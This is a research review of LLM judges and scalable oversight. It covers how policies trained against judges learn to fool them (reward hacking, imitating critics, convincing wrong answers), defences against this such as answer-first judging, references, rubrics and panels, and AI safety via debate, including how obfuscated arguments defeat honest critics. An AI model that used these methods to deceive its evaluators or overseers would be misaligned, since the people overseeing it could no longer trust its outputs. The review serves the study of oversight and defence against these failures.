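The best evidence from a larger model comes from Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's, which was about 67%, and rose to 72.6%. It then fell while the reward kept rising. When the reward was based on known answers instead, accuracy reached 77.3%.

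So training against a judge did help this policy at first, unlike Wang's small ones, but a developer without known answers wouldn't know when to stop. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the policy's answers contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. The judge's written evaluations also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. (The paper's main subject is debate as a remedy, which a later section covers.)

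The basic problem therefore isn't limited to tiny models, but the numbers from small models shouldn't be applied to large ones. A stronger policy can learn more before it starts to exploit the judge, and a stronger judge may not have the same weaknesses. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of their 14 patterns on at most 1.5% of problems, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also from 2026, accepted one of them 85% of the time.

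Short experiments can also miss problems that longer training would reveal. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the scores of policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. Wang's runs ended after 150 to 250 steps, and Lyu and colleagues' after 300.

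## Which changes to the judge make it harder to fool?

A reference-free judge can approve an answer because it looks plausible, without working out whether it is right. On school maths problems, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, removed nearly all of these errors by making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading.

### Making the judge answer first

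Zhou first produced wrong answers that fooled the judge. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K problems and judged them itself. Zhou then trained the model to make the accepted answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and repeated the cycle once. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy low. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

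Zhou then had several judges grade the trained model's answers:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary prompt | 91% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all three must accept | 55% |
| Qwen3-4B, told to solve the problem itself and reject if unsure | 71.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, must write its own answer first | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% |

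The 71.9% and 1.2% come from a subset of 128 problems, so the 1.2% is probably a single wrong answer.

Like the first judge, the larger model and the models from other companies failed because they rated a tidy solution by how it looks. Telling the judge to solve the problem didn't help much either. The reply format put the score before the explanation, so the judge could give a score before writing any working.

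Under the answer-first rule, the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own. A wrong answer gets through only when the judge independently makes the same mistake, so the false positive rate can't exceed the share of problems the judge gets wrong. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems, so its limit is 7%. When it was told to solve the problem itself but could see the answer, it accepted wrong answers at ten times that rate, so its solution must have depended on the answer it was shown. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2023, when GPT-4 graded maths better after solving each problem separately.

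Some of the improvement may come from the judge's extra reasoning, not only from its independence. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma as the policy, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problems first could write up to 2,048 and had its reasoning switched on.

The rule also prevented judge hacking when it was used as a training reward. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the policy's maths accuracy stayed flat.

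### When the judge can't solve the problem

Zhou also tested the rule on programming. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, a judge picked the one it rated best, and hidden tests checked whether that program worked. The overestimate is the share of chosen programs that the judge approved minus the share that passed the tests. Writing its own solution first cut an 8B judge's overestimate from 38 to 23 points. The 1.7B judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and its overestimate rose from 59 to 64 points.

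A weak judge would also reject many correct answers, because it accepts only those it can find itself. The maths experiment avoided both problems by making the policy answer without reasoning. The policy got 20% of the problems right, and the judge solved 93%. When the policy could reason, it got 84% right before training, and after training the judge overestimated its accuracy by only 9 percentage points.

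When the policy and the judge are similarly strong and the problems are difficult for both, the limit on false positives is loose. If they are two copies of one model, they are also likely to make the same mistakes. The method also needs a final answer that can be matched exactly, which essays and advice don't have.

### Giving the judge a reference

Giving the judge a reference answer can supply what it can't work out itself. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested 11 open models as judges on pairwise comparisons, with GPT-4o writing most of the references. Average accuracy rose from 72.3% with a standard prompt to 79.1% with a reference.

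Some of that gain came from better instructions. The researchers' own prompt without a reference already reached 73.7%, while an older prompt that said little about how to use references reached only 74.0% with the same GPT-4o references. The new prompt told the judge to check facts against the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. That last instruction may lead the judge to penalise a good answer that takes a different approach.

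Weak judges gained the most from references. Mistral 7B went from 61.2% with the researchers' own reference-free prompt to 69.6% with a reference, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9%. References the judges wrote themselves improved on the standard prompt by only about a point. This may be because a judge that can't do the task can't write a good reference for it either.

References can be cheap to produce. For a training experiment, the researchers generated 60,000 with DeepSeek-V3 for about $40. A Llama 3 8B model trained on its own verdicts scored 73.1 on AlpacaEval when it judged with references and 67.5 when it judged without them, although another LLM did the final grading.

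A reference only helps if the judge follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 AI judges whether an answer was correct according to the reference. The judges had to do little more than check whether the answer matched the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. Judges often rejected answers that matched the new reference, apparently because both the answer and the reference contradicted what the judges had learned in training.

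It can be useful for a judge to overrule a mistaken reference answer, but a judge that does so will also overrule a correct one that is newer than its training data. Fortunately, the effect was weaker for facts that change quickly, which the judges probably knew less firmly.

Prompting only partly solved the problem. On the same science questions, a more direct instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss from 48.7 to 34.1 points, while step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. GPT-5, a newer model, lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

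### Splitting the grade into checks

A confident tone can improve a judge's general impression of an answer, but it can't make up for a missing dosage if the rubric checks for the dosage separately. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that grades answers this way, requires each check to be clear, measurable and independent of the other checks, and to test only one thing.

The most favourable evidence for rubrics comes from *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), in which a strong model turned exams into rubrics and small judges applied them. The choice of judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the small judges showed no bias towards long answers or answers from their own model family. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. However, the official answer in the rubric accounted for nearly all of its effect, so the result mostly supports giving judges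 a reference answer.

Checks also specify what the judge should look for. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) had judges decide whether reports were acceptable. With free-form verdicts, Claude Sonnet passed every report that had missed a finding, and Claude Opus passed 75% of them. With twelve checks written by a model, the judges caught every flawed report but passed only 4% to 8% of the correct ones. Most of the checks that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. A person should therefore test model-written checks on some answers known to be good before relying on them.

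Broad criteria help much less. Soumik had five judges score answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before giving a verdict. Their agreement with human labels on MT-Bench changed by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points. Judges still score clarity and depth on a general impression, so a polished answer can do well on them.

*PReMISE* (2026) points out that one model with two rubrics is effectively two evaluators, so a bias test done with one rubric may not apply to another. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that a classifier could predict verdicts better than chance from the rubric text alone. This doesn't prove bias, because some checks are harder to meet than others and the classifier may infer this from their wording.

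A judge can also mark a specific criterion as met based on a general impression. To prevent this, *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) fixes the rubric in advance and makes the judge support its scores with evidence from the text. The method improved results overall, but not for every dataset and model.

### What instructions can do

The simplest change is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the judge to be strict or to ignore a bias. Hwang and colleagues found that such a warning weakened the effect of some persuasive appeals but not others. In Zhou's programming experiment, Llama 3.1 8B accepted none of the wrong programs under a strict prompt, but it also accepted only 10% of the correct ones. Under a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. The wording changed how lenient the judge was but hardly improved its ability to tell correct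 programs from wrong ones.

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a plain prompt. The next table shows agreement with the correct labels for some of them. "Combined" means the judge reasons step by step, fills in the five-part rubric and sees the answers in both orders, with differing verdicts counted as a tie. LLMBar is a set of answer pairs in which the worse answer has superficial appeal.

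| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, both orders | LLMBar, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |

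Step-by-step reasoning looks like the safest choice, since it never lowered agreement on either benchmark. Using both orders hurts on LLMBar mostly because of how ties are scored. If a judge's verdict changes with the order, asking once would give the right answer half the time. Asking in both orders gives a tie, which always counts as wrong on LLMBar because one answer is always better. On MT-Bench, where people called a tie in 24% of cases, the extra ties can raise agreement.

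A strategy that improves a judge's agreement doesn't necessarily reduce its bias. Soumik measured bias on pairs that should have ended in a tie, using net preference (wins minus losses), as for length. For Markdown over plain prose, the scores ranged from 0.10 (GPT-4o) to 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro), where 1 would mean that the judge always picked Markdown. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.68 to 0.49. The combined strategy raised the score to 0.73, even though it had improved Claude's agreement on MT-Bench the most. No strategy reliably reduced the preference for longer answers.

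GPT-4o's verdict probably still depended on the order of the answers in many cases, since judging ordinary MT-Bench pairs in both orders raised its share of ties from 4% to 21%. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible, based on a test where it was at most 0.04. But that test showed the judge two identical answers, and even the judges of 2023 called those a tie.

Soumik is the paper's only author, the experiments date from 2025, and the text is inconsistent about whether two or three of the improvements remain significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, the paper's advice on formatting is sensible. When formatting isn't part of the criterion, it recommends either giving both answers the same formatting before judging or telling the judge to ignore formatting.

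### Training the judge on biased examples

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* trained judges to resist 12 kinds of bias, including length, invented authority, flattery and position. For most of these biases, GPT-4o wrote plausible wrong answers that prominently displayed the biasing feature. The researchers first trained the judge, a 7B Qwen2.5 model, to imitate examples of careful reasoning, then used GRPO to reward it for choosing the better answer. They also trained reward models on the same examples.

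Their main measure is the share of correct verdicts that become wrong when a cue is added:

| Judge | Correct verdicts that become wrong | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| LLM judge, same training without bias examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| LLM judge, with bias examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Reward model, without bias examples | 30.4% | 74.3% | 58.4% |
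| Reward model, with bias examples | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% |

About 6 of the 16 points that the LLM judge gained came from ordinary training and the other 10 from the bias examples. But the bias examples also lowered scores on JudgeBench, where the labels mark objective correctness, from 53.4% to 49.7% for the LLM judge and from 62.3% to 58.3% for the reward model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no special training, changed only 10.2% of its correct verdicts because of the cues, so using a stronger model may be easier if you can afford one.

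After training, the judge was more accurate with the cue than without it, whereas a judge that ignored the cue would do equally well in both cases. The judge may have learned to mark answers down for having a citation or a confident tone. That would score well because the cue favours the worse answer in most of the tests, and the training examples reward the same shortcut. Rewriting may also have made some bad answers worse, which would raise accuracy. Putting the cues on the better answers would show whether training replaced a bias towards citations with a bias against them, or whether the rewriting explains the higher accuracy.

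### When a panel helps

A panel combines the votes of several judges. This helps when the judges make different mistakes, because the majority can then outvote a judge that is wrong.

Suppose three judges are each wrong on 20% of answers. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, because exactly two judges are wrong on 9.6% of answers (3 × 0.2² × 0.8) and all three are wrong on 0.8% (0.2³). If the three always err on the same answers, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so the two extra judges add cost without reducing errors.

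| How the errors overlap | Majority wrong |
|---|---|
| Independent | 10.4% |
| All three fail together on 10% of answers, and independently on the rest | 13.1% |
| Identical | 20% |

Real judges often accept the same wrong answers. In Zhou's maths experiment, Qwen, Llama and Gemma unanimously accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers, compared with 47% if their errors had been independent. Before the policy was trained, they unanimously accepted 44%, compared with about 24% for independent judges, so training created only part of the overlap. Requiring all three to agree was barely stricter than using Llama alone, which accepted 57% of the wrong answers, and the panel accepted only about 64% of the correct answers.

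The panel did better on programs. The three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong ones, while the strictest of them accepted 26%. The reduction is useful, but 16% is still more than twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

Giving judges a rubric doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes 23 cases in which human raters had marked a criterion as unmet. No judge agreed with the raters in more than 8 of them, so any two judges must have disagreed with the raters on at least 7 of the same cases. A mistake in a shared reference may also mislead every judge that follows it.

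Training a policy against a panel of judges can make the panel accept more wrong answers. When Zhou rewarded the policy only for answers that all three judges accepted, the panel's false positive rate rose from 41% to 73%. The policy had learned to make errors that convince judges in general, since a fourth judge not used in training went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

It is therefore better to add a judge that checks answers in a different way, for example by solving the problem first or running the code, than to rely only on choosing judges from different companies. If every judge must accept an answer, the panel's false positive rate can't be higher than that of its strictest judge, so one judge that solves the problem protects the panel better than several more that only read the answer. When judges disagree, the answer can go to a person, as a later section covers.

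## How are debate and cross-examination meant to expose a bad argument?

A judge that writes its own answer first is hard to fool, but only on problems it can solve. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for problems the judge can't solve. Two AI debaters argue in front of a judge, who may be a person or an LLM, and each wins by exposing errors the judge would have missed.

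In one version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, though both may give the same one. They then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, and both debaters can be copies of one model, so neither is stronger. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

### Why honesty should win

The case for debate assumes that the debaters can find flaws that the judge can't. Suppose the judge is a traveller who asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice then raises a problem the traveller may never have thought of, which is that their passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks.

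The argument also assumes that a flaw is easier to check than to find. The traveller, for instance, can look up how long the express service takes. If both premises hold, a debater who lies gives the opponent a way to win. The central claim of Irving and colleagues is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is right, both debaters should tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

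The policy that Wen and colleagues trained had no such opponent, so it could earn reward with a false argument that sounded right.

Even if honesty wins at equilibrium, training may not reach that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, lose their skill at refuting lies for lack of practice, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. They treat their central claim as something to test rather than a proven fact about people.

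### Narrowing the dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example of how a debate can settle a long argument. In a small version of it, Alice claims that there are 26 primes up to 100. There are 25, because she has wrongly included 91, which is 7 × 13. The rules make her split her count between two ranges, and Bob picks the range he disputes.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it |
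|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 in 89–90, 1 in 91 |

The judge checks that each pair of counts adds up, then checks whether 91 is prime. Alice could put the extra prime in another part of the range, but if her counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. Doubling the range adds only one more split, so checking a count up to a million takes about 20 splits.

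Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give a more practical example in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater writes a large change to a program, and a second debater, the critic, claims that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first debater traces the function step by step, the critic disputes what a library does at one step, and the first debater cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

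Debate works only if the judge lets the disputed step decide the whole debate, but people are used to weighing all the points on each side. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who hears a debater make one moving argument and one weak one may still believe the moving one after the opponent has refuted the weak one. Debate also works poorly when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it.

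### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question.

On its own, H can solve the problems in the class P. If a model proposes a solution and H only has to check it, together they can solve the problems in the class NP. A large sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check. Ordinary training on a judge's approval corresponds to this case, where the model proposes and H checks.

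With an opponent, a proposal x wins only if H still accepts it after every possible objection y. For a question q, the condition is

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which reads "there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts". Each further round adds another reply and extends the range of problems. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A beginner can't judge a professional's move, but can count the score after two strong players have played the game out.

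This result assumes that H never misjudges the final statement and that the debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion (*belief bias*), so a human judge may reject a true final statement. In a debate about advanced mathematics, the final statement may also contain terms the judge has never seen.

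### Cross-examination

A debater can make a false claim hard to refute by keeping a term vague. Suppose Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. She says that five are "between 1 and 11" and four are "between 11 and 20". If Bob disputes the first count, she lists 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. If he disputes the second, she lists 11, 13, 17 and 19. Each list looks fine alone, but together they count 11 twice. Bob could easily explain the trick here, but with an unfamiliar concept, the explanation might take more time than the judge has.

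Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe a remedy in *Debate update* for debaters who change their definitions to suit the current dispute. The system saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now being debated, so it can't tailor its definitions to it. For example, if an argument adds the counts from two ranges, the opponent can ask whether each range includes 11. If both do, the opponent can point out the double counting. If only one does, the count for the other range is wrong. If several copies answer the same question differently, the opponent can quote the contradiction to the judge. When the debaters are people, a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate answers in place of the copy.

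In the complexity analogy, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time to check. But cross-examination only tests whether a debater's answers are consistent, so a debater who sticks to one false story passes, and the opponent still has to find the false step.

*LM vs LM* (2023) uses a simpler version without a second answer or a separate judge. One language model, the examiner, questions a second model about a claim it has made and looks for inconsistencies that imply a factual error. This assumes a false claim tends to contradict the second model's other answers, so the method would probably miss an error the second model repeats consistently across its answers.

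### Errors that neither side can find

Bob could narrow the dispute about primes because he knew at every split which count was wrong. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could often make what they call an *obfuscated argument*, which has a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't say where the argument goes wrong.

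Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors, but no known method can find them in a practical amount of time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors.

They also give a general method for defending a false conclusion F. The debater chooses a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater can tell, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is false if A is false, and otherwise the second is. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, which gives four claims, exactly one of which is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a critic who has to guess at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching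 the false one.

The judge can't reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest critic can then say there must be an error somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, with one debater saying an error is unlikely and the other saying it is likely. Spot checks don't help much, since nearly every step of the dishonest argument is true.

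Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably learn to spot the RSA trick, because checking the proof behind the quick test is much easier than factoring the number. They found no similar sign in the physics arguments, and they could apparently construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for an error, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't overturn it.

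One approach is to make the debaters write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols of this kind in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that can use exponentially many. But the written argument can be too long for an AI to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out.

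### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the splitting but no longer requires the critic to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, says how likely each is to be true, alone and in combination. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and splits it further. In the last round, humans judge what is left.

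In each round, Alice gains if Bob's estimates are inconsistent and she correctly predicted the direction of his error. Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 90%, but his estimates for its parts imply only 60%. On average, Alice gains 0.3 if she said 90% was too high and loses 0.3 if she said it was too low, with either amount multiplied by a weight that grows each round.

Suppose Alice's argument depends on four subclaims, and neither she nor Bob can tell which one is false. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. Alice picks one at random and says that his estimate is too low. If a human then judges whether that subclaim is true, she gains 0.25 in three cases out of four and loses 0.75 in the fourth, so on average she gains nothing. To do better, she would need to know where the error is, so obfuscation no longer helps her.

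Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a strategy for giving probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth. The strategy needs only moderately more computation than Alice uses, as long as she makes few subclaims at a time. The bound on that computation includes the factor 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten.

An honest Alice has a harder time, because Bob can cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is changed from the true one with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε.

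Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 10 of the 40 are wrong. If each study has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority disappears is at most 4%, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 60 steps that must all be right, a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 60% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 60. Bob could reject the proof while being off by only one percentage point on each step, so Alice would have almost no error to show in any single step.

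If Alice knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. She still doesn't gain on average by arguing for false claims, so unstable arguments make the protocol less useful but not less safe. The researchers suggest that a computer could check mathematical proofs separately, leaving debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether another protocol could do without stability. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it uses the correct answers to construct one, so it doesn't show that training would find the strategy. The guarantee applies to average rewards, not to each verdict. It also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every subclaim and that human judgement in the last round is sound. An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability.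 Three researchers who have since become coauthors found and fixed the error.

### Does debate reward rhetoric?

A judge rewards the more persuasive debater, who may be wrong. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They reply that the opponent wins by exposing the deception. They also reject rewarding both debaters for seeming honest, because the two could then agree on the same lie.

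An opponent's reply exposes a bad argument only if the judge finds a true objection more convincing than a polished evasion. If the judge favors length or confidence, both debaters will learn to be long-winded or confident. If they become equally good at it, the effects may cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the content. But if style sways the judge enough, the judge may never consider the content.

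Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict doesn't remove every concern, because a debater can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination, they show that a debater can slant its statements slightly without hurting its chances of winning. The slanted statements convey information about a matter outside the debate, and the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

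To test whether truth or rhetoric wins, researchers would need questions that the judge can't answer alone but whose correct answers they know. They would have to train the debaters to win, with equal effort on the honest and dishonest sides, and then compare weaker pairs with stronger ones. If the honest side won 70% of debates between weak debaters and 80% between strong ones, skill would favour the truth. A fall to 60% between strong debaters would mean that skill favours rhetoric, as the objection claims.

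The experimenters should also vary style and content separately. Making a debater's statements sound more confident should hardly affect the verdict, while deleting the decisive objection should often change it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) uses prompts suited to this test. They keep the evidence and conclusion of a debater's turn the same and vary how the debater connects them.

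Finally, some of the false answers would need to be supported by obfuscated arguments. If the honest debater can easily find every flaw, a good result shows only that debate works when flaws are easy to find.

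## Do judges decide better after a debate?

The standard test of debate gives the debaters information that the judge lacks. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the usual design. Two debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, and each defends a different answer to a question about it. They can quote the story, and the system verifies their quotations. The judge, who hasn't read the story, hears both sides and picks one of the two answers, so guessing would be right half the time.

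Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for a single answer that has a 50% chance of being right. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a rater sees only one model's argument for its own answer.

### What a gain means

Whether debate seems to help depends a lot on what it is compared with. A judge who hasn't read the story and gets no help can do little better than guess, so almost any reliable facts from the story will improve the verdict. A gain over that judge shows that the debate conveyed information, but not that it made the judge better at spotting bad arguments. A judge who can read the story and answers alone is much harder to beat, because debate then has to improve the judge's reasoning.

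Consultancy is easy to beat when researchers assign the adviser's answer, because they make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, which Roger described in 2024, the adviser chooses its own answer. A capable adviser will mostly choose the right one, so a judge who trusts it will do well. Assigned consultancy is the better comparison if you worry that the adviser may be trying to mislead, while open consultancy is better if you want to know whether an opponent is worth adding.

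### When only the debaters have read the story

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns between people and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues found that judges were right 84% of the time after debates between skilled people, compared with 74% after consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not improve accuracy over consultancy.

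Khan and colleagues found that both AI and human judges were more accurate after a debate between AIs in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). AI judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without help. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, as the theory of debate predicts.

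However, debate helps less when the judge can read the story too, as Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. So part of the gain probably came from the debaters finding the right passage for the judge.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier paper by Kenton and others, extended the tests to maths, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still had an advantage over consultancy, but it was smaller. Judges weren't consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone, and debate could lower their accuracy when they were much weaker than the debaters or were the same model as them.

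### When the critic knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate helps some judges and not others when nothing is hidden from them. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle from ARC-AGI-2. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed, and then both argued their case. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

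They scored the judge by *macro-F1*. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the share of rejected solutions that are wrong with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for correct solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The "checked" columns show the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the solution itself.

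| Debaters | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

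The first three gains are statistically significant, although the gain for Qwen3.5 35B fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these three pairings, debate reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often it rejected correct solutions. For example, the critic could point to an input on which a program failed, and the judge could check it.

The researchers conclude that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the last two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked less after a critic had spoken.

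The first condition alone could explain these results, because a critic that is no better than the judge can offer little, however carefully the judge checks. The experiment can't show whether the second condition matters separately, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed together. *When Does Debate Help a Weak Judge?* (2026), a revised account by the same researchers, adds maths problems and describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge. But the judge's ability to solve the problems can't be the only factor, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself and a critic still helped it a lot.

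### One critique may be enough

The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all of the gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the three judges that had benefited gave the same verdict as after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A developer who only needs a verdict could therefore ask one independent critic to check each answer and skip the rest of the debate.

This agrees with earlier work on written critiques. Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues (2024) found the same for code. The models also reported problems that didn't exist, so someone still has to check their critiques.

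A single critique of this kind is closer to a second opinion than to the debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, because the critic could agree with the solution and had not been trained to win. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, which suggests that the judge mostly adopted the critic's better-informed verdict. That is useful if the critic is honest, but these results don't show much about how a judge would do with a critic that has learned to win.

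### People who already have an opinion

A judge with an opinion may side with whichever debater confirms it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants decided whether a claim was true, then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it or heard from a single GPT-4o consultant, and decided again. They could ask questions over three rounds, and the AIs had relevant sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

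| Participants | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Consultancy misled the mainstream participants but seems to have helped the sceptics, so debate's final lead over consultancy was 15.2 points in the mainstream group and only 4.7 among sceptics. The main text calls the sceptics' difference not significant (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01.

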